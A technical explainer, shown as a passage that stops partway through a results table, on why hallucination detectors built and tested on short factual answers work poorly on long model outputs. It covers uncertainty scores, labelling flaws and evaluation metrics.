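# Why existing hallucination detectors are impractical for long-form output

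## What a hallucination detector does and how a long answer differs from a short one

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. It sometimes produces a *hallucination*, which is content that sounds plausible but is false, such as an invented court case with a convincing name or a wrong birth year in an otherwise accurate biography. A *hallucination detector* estimates which parts of the output are false, so that a reader or another program can correct, remove or at least distrust them.

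People can do the same work by hand. For *HalluHard*, a test of how often models hallucinate in conversation, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had two postgraduate students check ten answers to questions about research papers. The answers contained a little over 120 statements, and the students needed around ten hours. That is too slow to do for every chatbot answer, so there is interest in automating it.

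### Errors about the world

Some errors contradict a document that the user supplied. If a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and the model's summary gives 60, a detector can find the mistake by comparing the summary with the contract. Other errors contradict facts about the world. If a user asks what year a treaty entered into force and attaches no document, the detector has no supplied text to check the answer against.

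*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which calls existing detectors impractical, addresses errors about the world. Fan and colleagues give a reason to separate these errors from contradictions of a source document. Whether a summary sticks to its document depends a good deal on how well the model follows an instruction to use nothing else, which is a different ability from getting facts right.

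*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) singles out one kind of error about the world, the *confabulation*. This is a false statement that is also arbitrary, so it changes when someone asks the model again. In the paper's example, the same model, given the same instructions, is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. By contrast, the model repeats a popular misconception from its training data every time. A detector that repeats the question can catch the sotorasib error but will miss the misconception.

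Farquhar and colleagues think that confabulations account for a large part of models' mistakes. Their repetition-based detector beat a rival that could in principle also catch consistent errors, which would be surprising if those were the main problem. But they inferred this from short answers by 2023 models such as LLaMA 2, and it may not hold for newer models.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

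Detectors differ mostly in what they use besides the answer itself. The signal that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to each *token* (a word or piece of a word), since a low probability means that the model gave much of the probability to other tokens. *Resampling* means having the model answer again several times and checking whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the term in the title of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, measures how widely these answers spread across different meanings. A detector can also ask a language model, the same one or another, whether a statement is true. Search-based verification splits the answer into statements and judges each against evidence from the web. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in producing each token.

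Some hallucination detectors give the whole answer a single score. Others score each *claim*, a short statement from the answer that can be true or false by itself, or each *entity span*, the exact stretch of text that holds a name, date, number or citation. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and treats everything that scores above it as suspect. Lowering the threshold catches more falsehoods but also flags more true statements. No existing detector avoids this tradeoff, because doing so would require ranking every false item above every true one.

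Suppose a detector scores fourteen claims, of which ten are true and four are false:

| Claims | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten true | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 |
| Four false | 0.22, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90 |

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random false item above a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here, there are 40 pairs of one false claim and one true claim. The false claim at 0.22 outranks four true claims, the one at 0.50 outranks eight, the one at 0.60 outranks nine, and the one at 0.90 outranks all ten. The false claim ranks higher in 31 of the 40 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.775.

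*Recall at 10% false positives* is the share of false items that the detector catches when the threshold wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. With ten true claims, that allows one false alarm. A threshold of 0.58 wrongly flags the true claim scored 0.80 and catches two of the four false claims, those scored 0.60 and 0.90, so recall is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch a third false claim but cause a second false alarm.

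AUROC tends to make detectors look more effective than they are in practice. Obeso and colleagues tested perplexity, a score computed from token probabilities, on long answers by Llama-3.1-8B. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 but caught only 36% of the hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate.

### One verdict or many

One of the example trivia questions in Farquhar and colleagues' paper is which European country has fado as its national music. The model answers "Portugal", and the test includes a reference answer to compare this with. Because the answer contains only one claim, a single hallucination score for the whole output is enough. If the score is high, the system can decline to answer without withholding any other claims.

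A longer answer can mix correct details with invented ones. Obeso and colleagues show a passage of legal text, full of names and specifics, in which the model invented the location "at his residence in San Diego" for an event but got other details right. A single score for the whole passage is of little use to a lawyer who wants to know what to strike out.

Length alone also makes whole-answer verdicts worse. The ten answers that the two students checked for *HalluHard* held about twelve claims each. If 5% of claims were false and errors fell independently, 46% of twelve-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. A detector that judged every whole answer correctly would then flag almost half of them, most for a single false claim. Real errors probably cluster, since one error leads to others, so the share would be lower than 46% but still far above 5%.

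A long answer calls for many verdicts, each tied to a place in the text, but that place is not always clear. In the sentence "Marie Curie won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics", the person and the prize are both real, but Albert Einstein won that prize. When every entity is real, there may be no single span to mark. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational and list them among the limits of their own detector, which looks for fabricated entities.

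"Long" has also meant quite different lengths to different people. The trivia-style answers in Farquhar and colleagues' main tests averaged 96 characters. For their test on longer passages, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people. The biographies averaged 442 characters, a short paragraph, and yielded 150 claims in all, about seven per person. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's answers on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' use of chatbots, average 3,185 characters, about seven times the length of the biographies.

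### How often long answers contain false claims

The hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, each followed by further questions in the same conversation. Fan and colleagues require the model to cite a source for its factual statements, and their automatic judge then looks up and reads the source. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 30.2% with web search and 60.0% without. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, the rates were 38.2% and 53.8%.

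These figures are high partly by design. Fan and colleagues picked niche topics, and they count a claim as hallucinated if either the citation or the content fails the check, so a true statement with the wrong source counts too. In coding, they score whole responses, and one invented function is enough to fail a response. Both models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, but the pattern of failures is still informative. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 with web search got the reference wrong for 7.0% of claims, while for 29.5% the source did not support the content. Most of the errors were in details that the model attached to a real paper, and a reader who only checks that the paper exists will not find them.

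LongFact, a set of questions that ask for long, detailed answers on well-documented topics, is at the other end. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact for the GPT-5 family, even without web browsing.

Ordinary use falls in between. In OpenAI's August 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%.

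Error rates have since fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates are roughly 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of deliberately hard prompts, including medical, legal and financial questions. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors again, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on prompts like these do not represent everyday traffic.

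As models make fewer false claims, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. The best detector in Obeso and colleagues' experiments reaches roughly 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate on long text. If such a detector checks 1,000 claims and 30% are false, as on *HalluHard*, it catches 210 of the 300 false claims and wrongly flags 70 true ones, so three in four flags are right. If 1% are false, as on LongFact, it catches 7 of 10 and wrongly flags 99, so about one flag in fifteen is right, and a reader will soon learn to ignore them all. AUROC and recall are the same in both cases because they don't depend on how common false claims are, so neither is enough to show this drop in precision.

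### Checking while the model writes, and checking afterwards

A detector can check the complete answer after the model finishes, or it can check the text while the model is still writing. The second approach, *live checking*, allows the system to act before anyone reads the error. Obeso and colleagues tried it on short factual questions. As soon as any token's score crossed the threshold, their system stopped the model and returned an abstention such as "I don't know".

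A detector that runs while the model is writing, rather than afterwards, has to keep pace with many tokens a second. That leaves no time for a web search on each statement. It also rules out most methods that check individual claims, because a claim can't be checked until its sentence is complete. Splitting an answer into claims usually means rewording them too, so they no longer line up with the original text.

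A check on a finished answer has no such deadline, but it is limited by how long people will wait and how much they will pay. A law firm about to file a brief can wait ten minutes for a report on its citations and will gladly pay a few dollars for it. A free chatbot handles millions of answers a day, and its operator can't wait that long or spend that much on each one. Live checking is therefore impractical when the verdict comes too late to be useful, and later checking is impractical when it costs more than the answer is worth.

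Obeso and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their September 2025 paper that existing hallucination detection methods are "impractical for real-world use" because they are "either limited to short factual queries or require costly external verification". The first criticism is aimed at methods such as semantic entropy, whose developers tested it mainly on answers of about one sentence. The second is aimed at search-based pipelines, above all SAFE and FActScore. These can handle long answers, but a single sentence can contain tens of claims, and each claim needs several searches and model calls.

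The narrower claim in the body of the paper is that cost and delay make the pipelines impractical for "real-time monitoring during generation", which is hard to dispute. The abstract's wording also covers finished answers, and for those the claim depends on how much a check costs and how long it takes.

Obeso and colleagues' own detector is a probe that runs as the model writes and adds almost no computation, but it makes too many mistakes. In their experiments with abstention, reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant giving up about half of the correct answers. They also call this approach, in its current state, impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

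## The short-answer tests on which detectors were developed

Researchers developed most hallucination detectors on question-answering datasets that pair each question with a short correct answer. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, and BioASQ covers the life sciences. SQuAD started as a reading test about Wikipedia passages, but detector studies often leave the passage out, so the model has to answer from memory. Farquhar and colleagues note that recent models, when given the passages, make too few mistakes on these datasets for a study of confabulations.

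### One question, one answer, one label

The procedure varies little from paper to paper. A model answers each question once at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes it stick to its most probable words. The detector scores that answer, and detectors that work by resampling also need several more answers, typically ten, generated at a higher temperature. A labelling rule compares the original answer with the reference answer and marks it right or wrong. Researchers then compute the detector's AUROC from the scores and the labels.

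Short-answer tests are attractive mainly because their answers are cheap to label as correct or incorrect. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* and tested it on TriviaQA and on CoQA, in which each question is about a supplied paragraph. They chose question answering because it is "easier to establish a ground truth without expensive human evaluation" there than in a task like summarisation, which they left for later work.

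Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 12,000 answers, which came from running six models on 400 questions from each of five datasets. The students who checked *HalluHard* answers by hand needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, 12,000 one-claim answers would take about 1,000 hours.

The format depends on each answer making one claim and each question having one right answer. Trivia questions mostly meet these conditions, but a request to explain a treaty or summarise a patient's options does not, because thousands of different replies could be correct and no dataset can list them. Even a short question can have more than one acceptable answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. Their method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged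 a confabulation. They also cite the example as a weakness of fixed reference answers, since either reply would probably do in conversation.

Their paper also shows how little text these tests involve. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so the answers averaged 96 characters (standard deviation 70). The biographies averaged 442 characters (standard deviation 122), so few can have run much past 700, which is still one paragraph. GPT-4 had no reference to check the biographies against, so the researchers labelled all 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. The paper therefore uses 12,000 labels for single sentences and 150 for claims from paragraphs.

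### Labelling by word overlap

GPT-4 was a fairly expensive labeller in 2023, and many papers used a simpler rule based on *ROUGE-L*, a score devised for grading summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual version of ROUGE-L is *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the length of the sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if this score was above 0.3.

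Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, collected examples of the rule going wrong. The scores below follow from the formula.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Wrong |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Wrong |
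| How many episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* season 14? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right |

The *Pride and Prejudice* error is the most common kind. If the reference is one word, a correct five-word answer scores 0.33 and passes, but a correct six-word answer scores 0.29 and fails. More generally, an answer that contains the whole reference fails once it is about 5.7 times as long as the reference. Reference answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or very short phrases, so a correct answer written as a full sentence is often labelled a hallucination.

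The rule probably did less damage at first. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of models without chat training, and got similar results when they required an exact match. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) points out that overlap scores date from a time when systems were trained on the dataset's own answers and so replied in the same form as the reference. Chat models add context and repeat the question. Farquhar and colleagues dropped word overlap for their sentence-length answers because the overlap with a short reference was "invariably too small", but others kept using it. Santilli and colleagues list eight ways recent papers turned overlap or similarity scores into labels, with ROUGE thresholds from 0.1 to 1.

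As late as 2024, *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues) cited a strong correlation with human evaluations as one reason TriviaQA and CoQA were popular. Whether that correlation holds depends on how the model phrases its answers.

### What happened when a language model relabelled the answers

Janiak and colleagues compared two ways of labelling short answers as correct or incorrect. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD without its passages, each "as briefly as possible". They labelled every answer once with ROUGE-L at the 0.3 threshold and once by asking GPT-4o mini whether the answer matched the reference in meaning.

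The two sets of labels differ widely for Mistral. Its accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o mini, so ROUGE-L had labelled as hallucinations at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o mini accepted. Showing Mistral five sample questions with very short answers made its own answers look more like the references. This raised its ROUGE-L accuracy to 20.9%, although its accuracy according to GPT-4o mini fell slightly, to 35.8%.

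Janiak and colleagues had three people judge each of 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to find out whether GPT-4o mini's or ROUGE-L's labels were more trustworthy. GPT-4o mini's agreement score with the human consensus was 0.723, against 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The evidence that GPT-4o mini's labels are better is convincing, but the exact scores are less so. Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers. Their description of the sample is also hard to reconcile with the results. If the methods disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would catch each real hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1, but the paper reports a recall of 0.957 for each.

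Santilli and colleagues ran a larger check, comparing seven labelling rules on 450 answers, each labelled by four annotators. They also found that language-model judges matched the human labels most closely.

The detectors' scores changed with the new labels. The table gives AUROC on NQ-Open when the models saw no sample answers. Length-normalised entropy averages the uncertainty in token probabilities over several answers. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how widely the model's internal activations spread. The last row uses answer length as the score.

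| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, GPT-4o mini labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
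| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%, the result for perplexity on Mistral's answers. That percentage is the fall of 0.268 divided by the new, lower score. Divided by the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%. Neither percentage is ideal, because guessing already scores 0.5. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, so about three quarters of its apparent skill was an effect of the labels.

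Semantic entropy's scores fell less. Averaged over the three datasets, its AUROC was nearly unchanged on Llama's answers, going from 0.751 to 0.760, but fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral's. A few scores rose, including perplexity's on Llama's TriviaQA answers, which went from 0.733 to 0.789. The old labels therefore changed the ranking of detectors as well as inflating many scores. On NQ-Open, eRank beats semantic entropy for both models with ROUGE-L labels but loses to it for both with the better labels.

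### Answer length as a detector

The last row of the table shows that, with ROUGE-L labels, counting the words in an answer beat every real detector on both models.

Santilli and colleagues explain that if a labelling rule makes random mistakes, every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. But if the mistakes depend on something that also affects the detector's score, such as length, the measured AUROC is biased, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

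Suppose, for example, that a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and that half of each group is long. Length is then unrelated to truth, so a detector that scores long answers as more likely to be wrong has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labelling rule marks every long answer wrong, as well as the short wrong ones, only the 25 short right answers are still labelled right. Of the 75 answers labelled wrong, 50 are long and rank above all those labelled right, and 25 are short and tie with them. With ties counted as half, the labelling errors raise the measured AUROC to 62.5/75, or 0.83.

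Janiak and colleagues produced a similar result with real answers from Mistral. They duplicated sentences, which adds no claims, and kept the ROUGE-L labelling. On NQ-Open, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The scores of several sophisticated detectors correlate strongly with answer length. Eigenscore's correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Semantic entropy's correlations were weaker, at 0.44 and 0.63, which fits its smaller losses. Perplexity rose with length for Llama but fell for Mistral, so a length correction developed on one model could make detection worse on another.

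Bad labels do not fully explain the link between length and error, because wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones even with GPT-4o mini's labels. When the models had seen five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better, at 0.732. For Llama, the best length measure was the variation in length between samples, which scored 0.751, against 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity.

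Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds context to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, and such a sentence is much longer than the one-word answers in the samples. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting. Refusals can't explain everything, because on TriviaQA Llama refused only 95 times and the variation in length still scored 0.806.

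Santilli and colleagues dispute how well length really predicts error. In their experiments with four models and four datasets, length baselines did well when word overlap determined the correctness labels but came last when a language model judged the answers. The link between length and error probably depends on the model and the prompt. For example, a model told to be brief may write at length mainly when it has no clear answer.

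The link between an answer's length and its correctness is unlikely to hold in long-form output, where length depends mostly on what the user asked for, and a thorough, accurate report is longer than a careless summary. Length also can't separate the true claims in an answer from the false ones, because they would all get the same score. If part of a detector's short-answer AUROC comes from length, the detector will lose that part on long answers, and we can't tell from the published scores how large it is.

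### Invented errors and natural ones

Another shortcut is to test detectors on hallucinations written on purpose. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on instruction. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) compared detectors on HaluEval and on three benchmarks of errors that models made unprompted, including its own, TRIVIA+. All four benchmarks give the model a source text and test whether the answer is faithful to it, so they cover contradictions of a document but not errors about the world.

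F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall. Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, but none reached 0.7 on any of the natural benchmarks. The most extreme case is a Mistral-7B model that Chen and colleagues trained as a detector. It scored 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, even though it had training examples from each. The invented errors evidently have a recognisable style that natural ones lack.

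For other detectors, part of the contrast comes from the different share of hallucinations in each dataset. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinations, compared with about 35% of TRIVIA+'s, and precision falls as hallucinations get rarer, which lowers F1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read the source and judged the answer, had an F1 of 0.825 on HaluEval and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. With the same recall and false positive rate on both, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.75, so the lower share of hallucinations accounts for more than half of the decline.

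Chen and colleagues also split the TRIVIA+ results by the length of the source text. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.725 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 on sources over 5,000, and Claude's fell from 0.712 to 0.621. "Long context" here means a long source document, and the answer itself may be short. The result still matters for long-form checking because a checker that retrieves evidence also has to read long documents. Even after two rounds of training, individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so the benchmark combines several votes for each sentence.

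TRIVIA+ still shares some features with the older tests. Its questions come from existing datasets, including TriviaQA. To find likely errors, Chen and colleagues kept the questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. This is a safer use of word overlap because people supplied the final labels. The annotators labelled each sentence, but the main test combines these labels into one per answer, which is "unfaithful" if any sentence is unfaithful.

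### Long reasoning with a short answer at the end

Some recent tests do use long text. Researchers have built detectors that read *reasoning traces*, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before answering. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answer.

Each detector received ten traces per question, altered in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer in every trace with the correct one, in a uniform format. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer. Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and each response keeps its original label, so a detector that assesses the reasoning should still be able to tell good traces from bad. The tests used five models and covered mathematics, graduate-level science, causal reasoning and a puzzle about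 tracking swapped objects.

A detector based on semantic entropy scored exactly 0.5 under FORCE in all 20 combinations of model and task. This is weak evidence against the detector, because it measures disagreement between answers and FORCE makes the answers identical. RACE is a better test case because it is meant to weigh the consistency of the reasoning as well as the answer. On the science questions with Gemma-3-27B, its AUROC was 0.59 under REMOVE but 0.24 under FORCE, which means that under FORCE it usually rated the bad traces as more trustworthy than the good ones.

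Zollicoffer and colleagues propose an alternative, TRACT, which counts surface features such as hedging words, question marks and the length of each step, and measures whether the ten traces share vocabulary. Its scores hardly change between FORCE and REMOVE, partly because it is designed to discard the answer announcement before scoring. The scores range from 0.45 to 0.84 depending on model and task. TRACT does not check whether any step is true, and several of its features again measure length.

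All of these tasks have a single correct final answer, and Zollicoffer and colleagues say that open-ended writing would need different tests. A biography or a survey of case law has no final answer by which to judge the rest, so a detector that relies on agreement between final answers has nothing to compare.

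## Why uncertainty scores for a whole answer fail as answers get longer

A detector can catch many false short answers using only the probabilities the model assigned to its words or the disagreement between repeated answers. The most common scores of this kind are perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy. They do worse on long answers, partly because of how they are calculated.

### Perplexity and token entropy

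At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running it picks one. *Perplexity* depends only on the probabilities of the tokens picked. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1, perplexity is 1. If every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 2.

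*Token entropy* also takes account of the tokens not picked. At one position in the text,

token entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary. Suppose the picked token had a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is 2 whatever the alternatives were. Its entropy is 0.69 if a single other token had the remaining 0.5, but 2.65 if fifty others had 0.01 each. To score a whole answer, a detector takes the average or the highest token entropy.

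Both scores mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". The model splits its probability among these three answers even though they mean the same thing.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is meant to ignore differences in wording. Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.

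Next they group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. GPT-3.5 checks for entailment with the question as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match. They compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, and start a new group if it matches none.

The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

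semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of group C. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A *discrete* version, for models whose probabilities aren't available, uses each group's share of the samples. If seven of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and three name KRAS G12D, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.61. With ten samples, it can range from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when they all differ.

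Semantic entropy works fairly well on short answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, its mean AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for *naive entropy*, which treats every wording as a separate answer. It was also stable across the three model families, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for each.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every added token. To compensate, Farquhar and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length, and that it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

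### Averaging hides a few doubtful tokens

The table illustrates what averaging does to perplexity. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 6 tokens: three at 0.05, three at 0.9 | 4.71 |
| 300 tokens: three at 0.05, the rest at 0.9 | 1.14 |
| 300 tokens: all at 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 300 tokens: all at 0.87 | 1.15 |

Three very improbable tokens, perhaps the digits of an invented date, dominate the short answer's score but raise the long answer's score only from 1.11 to 1.14. A slightly less predictable style, in which every token has a probability of 0.87, raises the long answer's score more, even though none of the tokens is doubtful.

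Leaving out the division by n doesn't help. The negative log-probabilities then add up to 9.3 for the doubtful 6-token answer and 31.6 for the 300-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9, so the confident answer looks over three times as uncertain. Santilli and colleagues point out that any score based on the raw probability of a sequence rises with length.

Another option is to score an answer by its least certain token instead of the average. But suppose that uncertainty about wording alone gives each token a 1% chance of having a probability below 0.05. A 6-token answer then has a 6% chance of containing such a token, and a 300-token answer has a 95% chance, so nearly every long answer would get a bad score.

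Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested both the average and the highest token entropy on twelve models that answer questions about images. They computed token entropy on a second answer generated at a temperature of 1. The AUROC of the average fell from 0.73 on short answers to 0.65 on sentences and 0.55 on long answers, while that of the highest value fell from 0.75 to 0.64 to 0.57. Dilution can't fully explain the drop, since the highest value in an answer is not diluted.

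Even passages that contain errors may not have much higher uncertainty scores. *Lost in Stories* (2026) studies long stories in which the model contradicts something it wrote earlier. In the passages with contradictions, perplexity was only 2.5% higher than in the whole text for one Qwen3 model and 5.5% higher for a smaller one. Entropy was 12% and 19% higher. The paper calls token-level uncertainty a reliable early warning, but a detector has to judge passages one at a time. These averages don't show how much the scores of passages with and without contradictions overlap.

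A threshold chosen on one kind of text also works less well on another. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds on one dataset to reach a given recall, then measured the recall on TriviaQA. One of their scores was average log-probability, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. With Llama-3-8B, its threshold missed the intended recall by 3 percentage points on average when chosen on other TriviaQA questions, and by 10 when chosen on maths word problems. The table above suggests that the error would be larger when moving from 6-token to 300-token answers, because a threshold of 2 would flag the short answer and pass every long one.

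### Grouping whole answers by meaning

Semantic entropy groups complete answers by two-way entailment, so a single difference puts two answers in separate groups even if they agree on most points.

Suppose an answer states 20 independent facts, and for each one the model gives the true version about 95% of the time and a different alternative each time it doesn't. The probability that two samples agree is 0.9 for any one fact but only 0.12 for all 20. About a third of the samples give the true version of every fact and form one group, while each of the others forms a group of its own.

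The next table gives the expected discrete semantic entropy for ten samples. In the last column, the model invents one of the facts anew in each sample.

| Facts in the answer | Two samples agree on everything | Entropy, all facts as described | Entropy, one fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.83 | 2.30 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 2.23 | 2.30 |

The score easily separates the sound answer from the invented one when each contains one fact, but with 40 facts, both scores are close to the maximum of 2.30, and chance variation between samples would hide the difference.

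Real answers provide some evidence of this effect. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD questions and the number of groups those answers formed. It also notes that discrete semantic entropy becomes constant as the number of groups approaches the number of samples. But the model's answers averaged about four words across the paper's question sets, so length may not be the cause. Hard questions could produce both longer answers and more disagreement.

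Answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) raises this objection to semantic entropy for questions that have several adequate answers with different meanings. Most requests for long answers are like this. For example, two good introductions to the French Revolution may share few facts, and neither may entail the other.

However, Seifi and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked about as well on long answers as on short ones. Its AUROC was 0.73 on short answers, 0.64 on sentences and 0.72 on long answers. Ten long answers formed 5.4 groups on average, rather than one group each. The cleanest comparison is on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions about images, for which they asked for concise answers once and complete answers once. The ten samples formed 5.6 groups when the answers were concise and 5.5 when they were complete.

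The illustration with independent facts doesn't describe these answers. A longer reply to a question about an image probably elaborates on one central answer, so most of its facts are right or wrong together. The entailment judge, a small model with 7 billion parameters, may also have missed differences in detail. The illustration should fit a biography or a survey of case law better, because neither has one central answer, but these results are a good reason not to assume that scores always saturate.

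Semantic entropy also becomes less useful on the long questions, even though the AUROC is stable. If a system must keep its error rate at or below 20% and uses semantic entropy to choose which questions to answer, it can answer 47% of the short questions but only 30% of the long ones. A perfect ranking would let it answer 78% and 70%, respectively.

Some newer scores still give the whole answer a single number, but they replace the groups with degrees of similarity, so that two answers that differ in one detail count as close. One of these, *kernel language entropy*, scored 0.74 on long answers in the image tests, slightly better than semantic entropy. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar score that also beat semantic entropy, but they tested nothing longer than a sentence.

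### Scoring each entity span separately

Scoring small pieces of a long answer helps a reader find the error, but it doesn't restore the accuracy that uncertainty scores have on short answers. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* because scores designed for short answers generalise poorly to long ones. Bakman and colleagues examined 19 uncertainty methods and found that those designed for short answers could be adapted to long ones but remained less effective there.

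Obeso and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, using three adapted uncertainty scores as baselines for their probes. They scored every entity span. For perplexity and token entropy, a span's score is that of its highest-scoring token. A single token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so the perplexity score ranks spans by their least probable token. Both scores exclude tokens outside the span, which removes the dilution problem.

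To compute semantic entropy, they cut the answer off just before the entity and had the model continue from there ten times. Each continuation could be up to twice as long as the original span. The median span in one sample of answers was five tokens, so the limit was typically about ten. GPT-4.1 then judged which continuations entailed each other, and the entropy over the resulting groups was the span's score.

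Comparing continuations for each entity is far too slow for live checking. Ten continuations per entity make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 judgments. An answer with 50 entities therefore needs 500 continuations and 4,500 judgments.

The comparison used TriviaQA for short answers, and LongFact and HealthBench (a set of medical conversations) for long ones. The table gives AUROC.

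| Score | Model | TriviaQA | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.651 |
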